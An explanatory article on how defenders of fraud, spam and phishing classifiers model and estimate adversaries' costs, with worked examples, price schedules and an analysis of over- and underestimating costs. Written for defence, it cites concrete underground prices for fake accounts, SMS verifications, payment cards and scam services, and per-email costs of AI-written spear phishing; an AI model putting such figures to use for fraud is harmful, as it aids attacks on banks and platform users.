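# Robust classifiers when the adversary's costs are wrongly estimated

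## What an adversary cost model is and how a robustness result depends on it

Banks, email providers and online platforms use classifiers to detect fraud, spam and phishing. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, here usually malicious and legitimate. An adversary can respond by changing malicious inputs until the classifier lets them through, which researchers call evasion. Most changes have a cost, such as the few minutes it takes to create an email address or the price of a new payment card. An adversary cost model is the defender's description of these costs, the changes the adversary can make, how much they will spend, and what they gain from a successful attack. A classifier is robust under such a model if few malicious inputs can evade it at a cost the adversary would accept.

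Every robustness result depends on a cost model, whether or not the paper states it. If a defender assumes that a usable payment card costs criminals $20 when they can buy one for $8, far more fraud may get through than the evaluation predicted, and the defender may have deployed the wrong classifier.

### A fraud detector and two kinds of adversary

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, worked with a public dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, some of them fraudulent. They supposed that a fraudster could change three things about a transaction. Software can disguise the type of device at a price they put at $0.10. A new email domain requires registering a new address, which is hard to automate, so they priced it at $0.20. A different type of payment card means buying a card, at roughly $20 on darknet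 markets. (How to find such prices is a subject of its own, which the next section takes up.)

Here x is the transaction as the fraudster would first have sent it, and x' is an altered version. The feasible changes, F(x), are all the versions the fraudster can produce; for instance, the amount must stay positive. The cost function c(x, x') is what the fraudster pays to turn x into x'. It can take almost any form, as long as leaving x alone costs nothing and any change costs something. Raising a value may cost more than lowering it, and switching between categories, such as from an Android phone to an iPhone, can have a price even though there is no natural distance between them. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues add up the prices of the individual changes, so a new device and a new email domain together cost $0.30, and all three changes cost $20.30.

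Three more quantities complete the model. The budget, B, is the most the adversary will spend on one attack. The gain, g, is what a successful attack is worth before costs, here the transaction amount. Attack profit is gain minus cost, so a fraudster who makes all three changes to push through a $200 payment earns $179.70.

A cost-bounded adversary makes any evasion that fits a fixed budget. If f(x') is the classifier's decision and y the true class, this adversary's problem is:

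find x' in F(x) with f(x') ≠ y, subject to c(x, x') ≤ B.

A profit-seeking adversary attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost by a chosen margin, m:

find x' in F(x) with f(x') ≠ y, subject to g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ m.

These adversaries can behave quite differently. With a budget of $30, the cost-bounded fraudster will spend $20.30 to get a $15 payment approved, at a loss of $5.30. The profit-seeking fraudster will not. But if altering a transaction leaves its gain unchanged, so that g(x') = g(x), the second condition rearranges to

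c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − m,

which is again a budget, only one that varies by example. At a margin of $150, the fraudster will spend up to $50 on a $200 payment and up to $1,850 on a $2,000 payment, and will not bother with a $15 payment at all.

The rearrangement fails when evasion reduces the gain. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) describes fraudsters who find that very large transactions attract attention and switch to many smaller ones. The gain then depends on x', and a single budget per transaction cannot represent the fraudsters' choice.

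The minimal evasion cost of an input is the least the adversary must spend to get it misclassified, and measuring it removes the need to fix a budget in advance. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) computes this cost exactly for phishing websites by trying combinations of changes, cheapest first, until one succeeds. The paper then plots, for each budget, the share of detected phishing sites whose minimal evasion cost exceeds that budget. The curve shows how a classifier performs at every budget, but it still takes the prices as given.

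### Adversarial training and perturbation limits

The cost model can also shape the classifier itself. Adversarial training means training on inputs altered as the assumed adversary would alter them. Let θ stand for the classifier's adjustable parameters, and let the loss be a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true class. The aim is then to

choose θ to minimise the average, over training examples, of the highest loss the adversary can cause with any x' such that c(x, x') ≤ B.

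Searching through real transactions for an affordable evasion can take thousands of queries to the classifier per example, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Kireev and colleagues use a faster approximation. They encode each transaction as a list of numbers, with a separate number for each possible device, email domain and card type, and allow fractional changes. Training then handles one batch of transactions at a time:

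1. Start from the unaltered transactions.
2. Work out which small change to each transaction would raise the loss fastest, and take a step in that direction.
3. If the altered transaction now costs more than B, move it back to the nearest point the adversary could afford.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered transactions, then go on to the next batch.

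To defend against a profit-seeking adversary, the defender replaces B with g(x) − m, or with zero where that is negative. In both cases the assumed prices and budget decide which altered transactions the classifier learns from. An evaluator who discovers a wrong price can rerun a test in an afternoon, but a defender has to retrain the classifier. Even with perfect prices, the defender trains against a slightly different cost function from the true one, because the approximate cost in step 3 never exceeds the real one and, for categories, uses the price of the cheapest available change. Training therefore covers everything the adversary can afford, along with some changes that nobody could make.

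A cost model lets the defender keep using features that are informative and expensive to fake. The defender could avoid relying on costs by blanking out every feature the adversary can change, but this lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs nobody has manipulated. On the payments data, blanking out the three features lowered it from 75.5% to 68.5%.

Research on image classifiers rarely mentions prices, but it makes the same kind of assumption. An image benchmark typically sets a perturbation limit: the adversary may alter a picture by at most some distance ε, for example by changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, write this limit as a cost function:

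c(x, x') = 0 if the distance between x and x' is at most ε, and infinity otherwise.

Standard adversarial training uses this cost function. Anyone who reports robustness at a given ε therefore assumes that every change within the limit is free and every change beyond it is impossible. The assumption has a rationale for images, since a person would notice a large change. With payments, as Kireev and colleagues point out, a visible change can still succeed.

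The two ways of measuring robustness also apply to image attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides these into fixed-budget attacks, which cause as much misclassification as they can within a limit, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes misclassification. The first kind measures evasion at a budget and the second measures minimal evasion cost, with budget and cost expressed as distance instead of money.

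### How the field came to assume known costs

Explicit cost models are older than perturbation limits. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a cost for each change to a message and makes the changes only if they cost less than the gain. In one version, a spam message that got through was worth 20 units and each added word cost one unit, so the spammer could add 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterward. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best response missed 93.

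That recovery is impressive, but the filter computed the spammer's best response from the same costs and gain that the simulated spammer used. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew all the other's parameters. They acknowledged that this assumption was standard in game theory but unlikely to hold in practice, and expected that each side could at least make a rough guess. They left imprecisely known costs to future work. Naveiro and colleagues reviewed later research and found the assumption still widespread. They judged it unrealistic in security, where adversaries' preferences and beliefs are not common knowledge.

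*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead relaxes the assumption that the adversary knows the classifier. The adversary has to probe the classifier with test messages to find the lowest-cost message that gets through. The cost function multiplies the size of the change to each feature by a weight specific to that feature. The costs are still fixed and known to the adversary, and the defender's knowledge of them is not part of the problem.

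After researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes could fool image classifiers, the field largely moved from costs to geometric distances. Kireev and colleagues returned to costs because distances are poorly suited to payments and loan applications. They say the main limitation of their defences is that the defender must get the adversary's objective, prices, budget and gains right, and they call for more work on what happens when the defender gets them wrong.

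### Four kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is any difference between the assumed cost model and the true one, which consists of the prices the adversary faces and its budget, gains and available actions. Sorting these errors into four kinds is useful because each kind does different damage and needs different checks.

The simplest error is in the overall level of prices. For a cost-bounded adversary, getting every price wrong by the same factor is equivalent to getting the budget wrong. If true prices are k times the assumed prices c(x, x'), the condition k × c(x, x') ≤ B is identical to c(x, x') ≤ B/k. A defender who sets all prices at twice their true value is in effect assuming half the adversary's true budget. For a profit-seeking adversary, a wrong estimate of the gain has a similar effect, since it shifts the budget for that example.

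Errors in relative costs are harder to spot. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lowd and Meek show that an adversary who can adjust features continuously does best against such a classifier by changing the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. Suppose feature A has weight 10 and an assumed cost of 5, and feature B has weight 3 and a cost of 1. The ratios are 2 and 3, so the defender expects the adversary to change B. If A really costs 3, its ratio is about 3.3, and the adversary changes A instead.

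A defender can also have every price right and still combine them wrongly. This is an error in the form of the cost function. Adding up prices for each transaction, as Kireev and colleagues do, implies that a fraudster buys a new card every time. If one $20 card serves for ten payments before the bank blocks it, the cost per payment is $2. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, use a cost function that separates the form from the relative prices. They study strategic classification, in which the people classified, honest ones included, change their features at a cost to obtain a good result such as a loan. Their cost function is

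c(x, x') = φ(‖Σ^½ (x' − x)‖).

The matrix Σ sets the cost of moving each feature relative to the others, the norm measures the total size of the weighted move, and φ converts that size into a cost. Each further step costs the same as the last if φ is linear, but less if φ is logarithmic. A defender could estimate Σ well and still choose the wrong φ.

The last kind concerns the adversary's objective and the list of available actions. A defender might prepare for an adversary with a fixed budget and face one who spends in proportion to what a successful attack is worth. Or the adversary might have a move that the defender never listed, which amounts to assuming that the move has infinite cost. Estimating the costs of the listed actions more carefully will not reveal the missing one. Allagan and colleagues, for example, let their phishers remove suspicious signs from a website but not insert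 reassuring content or trick the software that extracts the features. They note that adding such tactics could only lower the minimal evasion cost or leave it unchanged.

### What an error can upset

An error in the estimated costs can invalidate one kind of conclusion and leave another intact, so its importance depends on what the evaluation is for. Some evaluations estimate an absolute quantity, such as the share of frauds that can evade the detector on a budget of $10. Others rank defences to choose one. Others identify the features that most evasions exploit, so that engineers know what to fix.

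In the phishing study, Allagan and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 unit to a small change in a website's surface features, roughly what a phisher can do within a day, and found a median minimal evasion cost of 2 units. Doubling the surface costs for one of their classifiers also doubled the median, to 4. But the three features that evasions used most stayed the same, in the same order, even when surface costs quadrupled. A security team could therefore act on the feature ranking with only a rough idea of the costs, but it would learn little from the median without knowing how much effort a unit represents for a real phisher.

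Rankings fall somewhere in between. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, every word cost the same to change, and an adversary with a dictionary of 23,000 words typically had to change 23 words to get past one filter and 10 to get past another. Doubling the cost per word would double the cost of evading each filter and leave the first ahead. But if the words that defeat the first filter cost much less to add or disguise than the others, the order could reverse. A ranking at one fixed budget is more fragile, because an error in the overall cost level alone can overturn it.

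An invented example with the fraudster's prices shows how. Two detectors each catch the same 100 frauds before any manipulation, and they treat legitimate payments equally well. The defender assumes a budget of $10 and a card price of $20. One detector relies on card type. Of the 100 frauds, 10 can evade it through cheap changes of device and email, 50 more can evade it only with a new card, and 40 cannot evade it. The other detector relies on email and device. The cheap changes let 30 frauds evade it, and the other 70 cannot evade it.

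| Frauds that evade, out of 100 | Card costs $20 (assumed) | Card costs $8 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Card-reliant detector | 10 | 60 |
| Email-reliant detector | 30 | 30 |

The defender deploys the card-reliant detector and reports that 10% of these frauds will get through, but 60% do. The effect would have been the same if the card price had stayed at $20 and the true budget had risen to $25.

Two quantities measure the damage. Write E(f, assumed) for the error rate of classifier f under the assumed cost model and E(f, true) for its error rate under the true one. Reporting error is the difference between the rate that the evaluation states and the rate that occurs:

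reporting error = E(f, true) − E(f, assumed).

In the example it is 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points. It can also be negative, when the defender has overestimated the adversary. Regret is the extra error of the chosen classifier over the best one available had the true costs been known:

regret = E(f, true) − the lowest E(h, true) among all available classifiers h.

Here it is 60 − 30 = 30 points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use the same comparison under the name of excess risk. (In research on systems that update repeatedly, regret usually means a total accumulated over many rounds, which is a different quantity.)

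Reporting error can be large even when regret is zero. Suppose that 35 more frauds could have evaded the email-reliant detector with a new card. That detector would have missed 65 frauds at the true price, and the card-reliant detector, which missed 60, would have been the right choice. The reporting error would still be 50 points, but the regret would be zero. Reporting error matters to a bank that is setting aside money for fraud losses, while regret matters to a bank that is choosing between two products.

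The defender can't know either figure when making the decision, because both depend on the true cost model, but can calculate them for each cost model that might be true. The uncertainty set is Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's term for the cost functions that the defender considers possible. It has to be large enough to include the true cost function, but a larger set means that a single classifier has to withstand more adversaries.

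## Estimating prices, budgets and gains as ranges

To build an uncertainty set, the defender needs a plausible range for every price in the cost model, as well as for the budget and the gain. One workable order is:

1. List everything the adversary could do to change the classifier's inputs, including buying a ready-made result.
2. Choose a unit: money, elapsed time or hours of labour.
3. Find a source for each price, and separate what the adversary pays once from what they pay for each attack.
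4. Record a low, central and high value for each price, with the date of the evidence.
5. Note which prices are likely to move together.
6. Do the same for the budget and the gain.

Two of the studies in the previous section include full price schedules, one in dollars and the other in time-based units. Both give a single value for each action, so neither reaches step 4, but they show how much judgement the earlier steps involve.

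### A schedule in dollars

Kireev and colleagues priced changes to Twitter accounts (where the classifier looks for bots), card payments and applications for home loans.

| Data | Change | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 | Number of followers |
| | Tweets or replies posted | $2 | |
| Card payments | Device type | $0.10 | Transaction amount |
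| | Email domain | $0.20 | |
| | Card type | $20 | |
| Home loans | Email, or day and hour of application | $0.10 | Loan amount |
| | Each extra $1 of income | $1 | |
| | Phone details | $10 | |
| | Temporary changes, such as car ownership | $100 | |
| | Forged documents or a permanent change of status | $1,000 | |
| | Credit score | $10,000 per operation | |

The evidence for these prices varies greatly. Kireev and colleagues took the SIM and card prices from darknet markets, and estimated the Twitter prices from what accounts sell for there. They chose the $1,000 for a forged diploma and the $10,000 for a credit-score operation only as illustrations. Anyone who reuses the schedule should put a much wider range around those two figures.

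The credit-score price also depends on an assumed formula. In credit piggybacking, an applicant pays someone with an excellent record to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues suppose that each operation moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so that going from a score of s to a score of s' costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − s) / (1 − s')).

Moving a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, as does moving it from 0.9 to 0.95, because each move halves the distance to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.95 costs about $33,000. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the credit agencies knows how the scores really respond. A defender would therefore need a range for the price of an operation and at least one alternative to the halving rule.

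The gains need checking too. They must be in the same unit as the costs, but the gain from a Twitter bot is measured in followers and the costs are in dollars. Subtracting the costs from the gain without converting values each follower at $1. For home loans, the full loan amount is a fair estimate of the gain for an applicant who plans to disappear with the money, but it is far too high for one who plans to repay.

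Kireev and colleagues suppose that the adversary can change an account's age by buying another account, but their schedule has no price for doing so. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that a determined adversary can buy accounts created years ago, with a believable history of posts. A feature that takes years to build honestly can therefore have a cash price, and a defender who lists only what the adversary can do personally will miss that price.

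### A schedule in time

Allagan and colleagues based the cost of each change to a phishing website on how long it takes. Each feature of a site looks suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Moving up one step costs 1 unit for surface features that can be changed in a day, such as links and forms, 3 units for features such as the length of the domain registration, and 4 units for domain age, traffic and other infrastructure that takes weeks or months to build up. Making a suspiciously young domain look legitimate takes two steps and therefore costs 8 units. A stricter version of the schedule makes that change impossible.

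The reasoning is based on records of real phishing campaigns, which lasted a median of less than 21 hours. Since 95% ended within 72 hours, most phishers have time to edit a page but can't wait for a domain to age. Classifying some features still took judgement. Allagan and colleagues treat a site's security certificate as a surface feature because a phisher can get a free one within a day.

However, the units aren't days, since four one-day changes cost 4 units and so does a single change that takes several weeks. A budget of 4 units allows either, even though a three-day campaign is too short for the slow change. Allagan and colleagues rely more on the order of the costs than on their size, and they leave converting the costs into money as an open problem.

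Elapsed time is generally an awkward unit for pricing an adversary's actions, because waiting takes little work and an adversary can wait for many things at once. A phisher who registers fifty domains pays fifty registration fees, but can leave them all alone over the same two months. It is usually better to price actions in money and treat time as a deadline. An adversary who can't finish an action before the campaign ends needs to have prepared it in advance or bought it from someone who did.

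### Market prices

Markets are the best source of price estimates where they exist, and the best measured is the market for fake-account verification. Most platforms text a code to the user before opening an account. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes for people who want accounts in bulk. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), tracks the daily price for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Prices also varied by platform, from a global average of $0.10 for Instagram to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

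These are average asking prices. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights each price by the number of verifications in stock and excludes vendors who hide their prices behind a login. The cheapest offer for a given platform will be lower than the average.

The relevant price also depends on how often a purchase works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged $0.26 and gave no refunds for failures, a working account would cost an average of $0.26 / 0.21 = $1.24 from the first vendor and less than $0.29 from the second.

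The price of a usable account also depends on how long accounts last. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that a ready-made fake account in 2025 cost about 1.3 euro cents on X and 7.2 on TikTok. They also bought fake likes, comments and other engagement, and found that five weeks later X had removed 82% of the accounts that delivered it and TikTok 4%. If accounts for sale disappear at the same rates, one that survives five weeks costs about 7.2 cents on X (1.3 / 0.18) and 7.5 on TikTok (7.2 / 0.96), which eliminates most of the apparent difference in price.

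A price estimate can also go wrong when the market sells a different unit from the one the classifier measures. COTSI cites a 2022 estimate that €10 buys 10,000 likes. The Twitter feature in Kireev and colleagues' schedule is likes *per tweet*, so raising it by one on an account with 500 tweets takes 500 likes. At the 2022 rate, those likes cost €0.50, roughly twenty times the $0.025 in the schedule.

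Advertised prices for what sounds like the same product can differ enormously. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling access to trusted Google advertising accounts for £5 to £300. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found buyers offering people $12–15 to create a US Gmail account with a Google phone number, and $150 for an account on a US financial platform. These offers show what some adversaries would pay, while a vendor's list shows what sellers hope to get. The Gmail offers are far above the price of a text-message verification, perhaps because the buyer gets an account opened by a real person. A defender should record the price of the version that would get past the classifier.

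### Judgement, incident records and timed work

Some actions, such as forging a diploma, have no published price index, so the defender has to ask people who know the trade, such as fraud investigators. It helps to ask several of them separately. Asking for the low and high values before the central one also helps, because people tend to stay close to the first number they name. The defender and the experts can also agree on what the ends of the range mean, for instance that the expert expects the true price to fall below the low value only one time in ten.

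Incident records show what adversaries did, how long they kept going and how much they took. They can also bound a price. If fraudsters keep buying new cards to make $60 payments, the cards probably cost them less than $60 per payment. But the records include only attacks that somebody noticed, and money is hard to follow. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could reliably trace only four of ten payments in their own experiment from end to end. (Inferring costs from observed attacks more systematically is the subject of a later section.)

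When an attacker's main cost is labour, the defender can estimate it by timing the work. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues researched four people by hand and wrote each a personalised phishing email, which took about 34 minutes per person, or $8.50 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. Their AI tool did the same work for about four cents. Having a person check and correct the tool's drafts took under three minutes each. In a test on 101 people, 54% of those who received the fully automated emails clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts.

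This is good evidence that AI has made a skilled task very cheap, although the four cents covers only model fees and not the work of building the tool, which the researchers say took significant effort. The models date from 2024, so an adversary today could probably get the same quality for less.

It is harder to say how much less an attacker spends. *SpearBot* (2024) put the cost of generating a phishing email at $0.13–0.15, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put it at $0.002–0.004. These figures describe different methods, so a defender shouldn't treat them as a trend. Both calculations use the same fees of $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $30 per million of output, but SpearBot uses far more tokens on each email because a second model criticises the draft, which is then revised.

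### One-off costs and reuse

Some costs recur with every attack and others don't. Antipov (2026), in *Скам как стартап по подписке* ("Scam as a subscription startup"), reports on a ready-to-use cloud service for scammers that costs $3,000 a month. The average cost of an attack is then

fixed cost / number of attacks + cost per attack.

The subscription adds $30 to each attack for a scammer who makes 100 attacks a month, $0.30 for one who makes 10,000, and $0.03 for one who makes 100,000. The defender therefore needs a range for the number of attacks per month as well as for the subscription price.

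The defender can use the average cost to judge whether attacking is worthwhile at all. But once the scammer has paid the monthly fee, it no longer affects whether to make one more attack. A defender who evaluates single transactions by spreading the fee over all of them can wrongly conclude that small frauds aren't worth the scammer's time.

Reuse can be limited, as when one SIM card supports only so many accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give a formula for this case. If a shared resource costs K and supports s accounts, and each account costs a further a, then n accounts cost

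K × ⌈n/s⌉ + n × a,

where ⌈n/s⌉ is n/s rounded up to a whole number. They applied it to prices from 2013–14 for Google accounts. A single-use verification code cost $0.14, and the other expenses came to $0.0057 per account. Sixty accounts with a code each would cost $8.74. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and adversaries were using one number for at least five accounts. Twelve cards would therefore be enough for the same sixty accounts, at a total of $2.02 or $5.38. A defender who assumed one number per account would overestimate the cost by a factor of 4.3 or 1.6.

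The market price of accounts at the time fits this explanation. The cheapest phone-verified accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.1457 it cost to create one with its own code. When Maleki and colleagues replaced the old code price with recent COTSI prices, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. They had to keep the old SIM prices because no current source reports all the figures together.

### The average attacker and the cheapest-placed one

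Adversaries don't all face the same prices. In Maleki and colleagues' example, someone who already owns a SIM card with room for another account pays $0.0057 for that account, while a newcomer who buys a code pays about 26 times as much. Prices also vary by country. A Facebook account registered in one country can be used to target another, so a US defender has to consider the cheapest price anywhere. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an adversary who wants to look local has to pay the local price.

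Which attacker to price depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A bank forecasting fraud losses needs the whole mix of attackers. A bank that wants a guarantee needs the cheapest-placed one, since a classifier that withstands this attacker also withstands those who pay more for the same actions. Kireev and colleagues make this argument when they say that the defender needs only a lower bound on costs. (The next section considers what the defender gives up by setting that bound too low.)

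An estimate should separate differences between attackers from the defender's uncertainty. If a schedule gives $0.01 to $0.15 for a new account, this could mean that some attackers pay one cent and others fifteen, or that all attackers pay the same price and the defender doesn't know what it is. More research would narrow the range only in the second case, because in the first the attackers actually pay different prices.

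### Prices that change, and prices that move together

Prices can change quickly, so each one needs a date. The Cambridge researchers found that the average price of a verification rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but they found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that fake accounts cost more in 2025 than in 2024 on every platform with figures for both years. But the lowest verification prices rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok.

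Rules can change a price more than the market does. Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended Russian verifications. If a defender had recorded Russia's $0.08 as the low value in July, that value would have been out of date within two months. Rule changes can also help the adversary. Verified status on Twitter was a strong sign of a real person until the platform, now X, began selling it in late 2022.

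Some prices move together because they depend on the price of the same item. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and verifications are expensive in countries where SIM cards are expensive. If SIM cards become cheaper, fake accounts will probably become cheaper almost everywhere at once. In the home-loan schedule, four phone features cost $10 each because Kireev and colleagues based all four on the price of a SIM card. If one of those prices falls, the other three will most likely fall too, but a defender who varied the four independently would rarely test that case.

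### Budgets and gains

Budgets are harder to estimate than prices, since no market lists them. Kireev and colleagues tested a range of budgets rather than trying to find the right one. They used $1, $3, $10 and $30 for payments, and budgets from $1 to $10,000 for home loans. If the adversary seeks profit, the defender can instead work out the budget from the adversary's gain.

The transaction amount is usually too high a figure for the gain. A fraudster who buys goods with a stolen card may resell them at a discount, and a later check may block the payment. Heiding and colleagues handle the same problem in phishing by multiplying the money from a successful attack by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to payment. For card fraud, a similar estimate is

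expected gain = amount × share the fraudster keeps × chance that the payment survives later checks.

Suppose the share is between 30% and 80%, with a central value of 50%, and the chance is between 40% and 90%, with a central value of 60%. A $200 payment is then worth $24, $60 or $144 to the fraudster. All three values exceed the $20 price of a new card, so buying one is profitable across the whole range. A $40 payment is worth $4.80, $12 or $28.80, so whether buying a card is profitable depends on the true share and chance. The lowest and highest values assume that the share and the chance are both low or both high. If the two are unrelated, this is unlikely, and the realistic range is narrower.

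### Writing the ranges down

A defender of a US platform might record three of the prices above like this:

| Action | Low | Central | High | Evidence | Moves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify one account | $0.10 | $0.26 | $1.24 | University of Cambridge, year to July 2025: UK average, US average, US average at 21% success | SIM prices |
| Write one tailored email | $0.002 | $0.04 | $0.71 | *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 2026; Heiding and colleagues, 2024, without and with a human check at $15 an hour | AI fees, wages |
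| Rent a scam service for a month | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | One price from Antipov, August 2026; the rest is judgement | Unknown |

The high value for an email is the cost of an AI draft that a person has checked. The range excludes the $8.50 cost of writing one by hand, because an adversary who can get equally effective emails for a few cents has little reason to pay that much. Each row's range should cover what the adversary might pay for the cheapest method that works, and should include a costlier method only if the cheaper one might be unavailable to them.

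## What follows from setting the adversary's costs too high or too low

A defender who has a range for each cost must still choose specific numbers for the evaluation. Kireev and colleagues argue for using a lower bound, which here means the low end of the range. Their argument takes only a few lines to prove, but it depends on conditions that often fail in practice.

### Why low cost estimates are safe

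Let c, B and F(x) be the true cost function, budget and feasible changes, and write ĉ, B̂ and F̂(x) for the versions the defender assumes. The attacks that a cost-bounded adversary can really afford are

A(x) = all x' in F(x) with c(x, x') ≤ B,

and Â(x) is the same set under the assumed model. Suppose that the defender has erred only on the side of caution:

- every change in F(x) is also in F̂(x);
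- ĉ(x, x') ≤ c(x, x') for every change;
- B̂ ≥ B.

Any attack x' in A(x) is feasible under the assumed model. It is also within the assumed budget, because ĉ(x, x') ≤ c(x, x') ≤ B ≤ B̂. The assumed set Â(x) therefore contains A(x).

The classifier fails on a malicious input if at least one affordable version gets past it. A larger set can add such versions but can't remove any. If legitimate inputs stay as they are, it follows that for every classifier f

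E(f, true) ≤ E(f, assumed).

The reporting error is then zero or negative, no matter how the defender trained f. The same argument works for a profit-seeking adversary if the assumed attack profit is never below the true profit and the assumed margin m is no higher than the true margin.

The proof doesn't show whether f was a good choice. A cautious defender can still bound the regret, because manipulation never lowers a classifier's error below its error on clean inputs. The regret is therefore at most the stated error of f minus the lowest clean error among the available classifiers. The defender can calculate both without knowing the true costs.

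### What each mistake costs

In an invented example, a detector gives every input a score and flags those above a threshold t. Legitimate and malicious inputs are equally common, and their scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary can lower a malicious score by up to s points. If each point costs $10 and the adversary's budget is $15, then s is 1.5. A defender who thinks each point costs $30 will assume that s is 0.5.

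Write Φ(z) for the share of an N(0,1) distribution that lies below z. The error rate is the average of the false alarms and the missed attacks:

E(t, s) = ½[1 − Φ(t)] + ½Φ(t − 3 + s).

The best threshold is halfway between the mean legitimate score and the mean malicious score after manipulation, which is (3 − s)/2.

| | Costs set too high (assumed s = 0.5, true s = 1.5) | Costs set too low (assumed s = 1.5, true s = 0.5) |
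|---|---|---|
| Threshold chosen | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| False alarms | 10.6% of legitimate inputs | 22.7% of legitimate inputs |
| Missed attacks | 40.1% of malicious inputs | 4.0% of malicious inputs |
| Stated error | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| Actual error | 25.3% | 13.3% |
| Best possible error | 22.7% | 10.6% |

A defender who sets the adversary's costs too high reports an error of 10.6% and gets 25.3%. The reported error is off by about 15 percentage points, but the regret is less than 3 points, because a defender who knew the true costs could not have got below 22.7%. A defender who sets the costs too low gets an error about 9 points lower than reported, and the regret is again less than 3 points.

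The regret is small because the error curve is flat around the best threshold. For small mistakes in s, the regret grows roughly with the square of the mistake, while the reporting error grows in proportion to it. Halving the mistake in the table, so that the defender assumes s is 1.0 when it is 1.5, halves the reporting error to 7.5 points and cuts the regret by about three-quarters, to 0.7.

This is reassuring for someone tuning a threshold, but much less so for someone choosing between finished products. No flat curve connects a detector that relies on card type to one that relies on email, which is why using the wrong card price in the earlier example led to a regret of 30 points.

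Caution also has a downside that the error rate only partly reflects. Lowering the detector's threshold from 1.25 to 0.75 raises the number of legitimate inputs wrongly flagged from 106 to 227 per 1,000, while reducing the number of malicious inputs missed from 106 to 40 per 1,000. The error rate treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, but a bank that loses customers over blocked payments may consider false alarms worse.

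### Checking the conditions

Setting low costs for the listed actions can't make up for leaving an action out. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this with detectors of malicious PDF files. They used EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real malicious PDF while keeping the malware working. They repeatedly attacked a detector with EvadeML and added the successful evasions to its training data. The retrained detector was robust to EvadeML but fragile against other real attacks.

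Training against an abstract adversary was more successful. This adversary could edit the detector's features directly, except for a few "conserved" features that the malware needs in order to work. The resulting detectors withstood every real attack tested, even those that could alter the conserved features. Training against a realistic simulation of one attack may protect against little else, so a broad description of what an adversary can do may be a better defense against attacks the defender has never seen.

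However, assuming an unrealistic adversary is not always cautious, because the proof requires the assumed set to contain the true one, and even a very large set may not. Without the exception for conserved features, training against the abstract adversary left detectors based on file structure too weak against EvadeML. Tong and colleagues also point out that the size of a change is a poor guide to its cost. Adding many objects that do nothing changes a file a lot but leaves the malware intact, while the small change of removing one script tag may break it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that, across text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, training on unrealistic attacks sometimes protected a model as well as training on realistic ones did, and sometimes helped only a little.

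A defender can never be certain that the list of actions is complete. Dai and Xiang (2024) argue in *Position* that a defence should therefore include a way to adapt the model quickly once a new type of attack appears.

A low estimate of the adversary's budget can cancel out a low estimate of the prices. Suppose a card costs $20 and the fraudster will spend up to $30. A defender who cautiously estimates the price at $16 but the budget at $15 will wrongly conclude that the fraudster can't afford a card. Underestimating a profit-seeking adversary's gain has the same effect.

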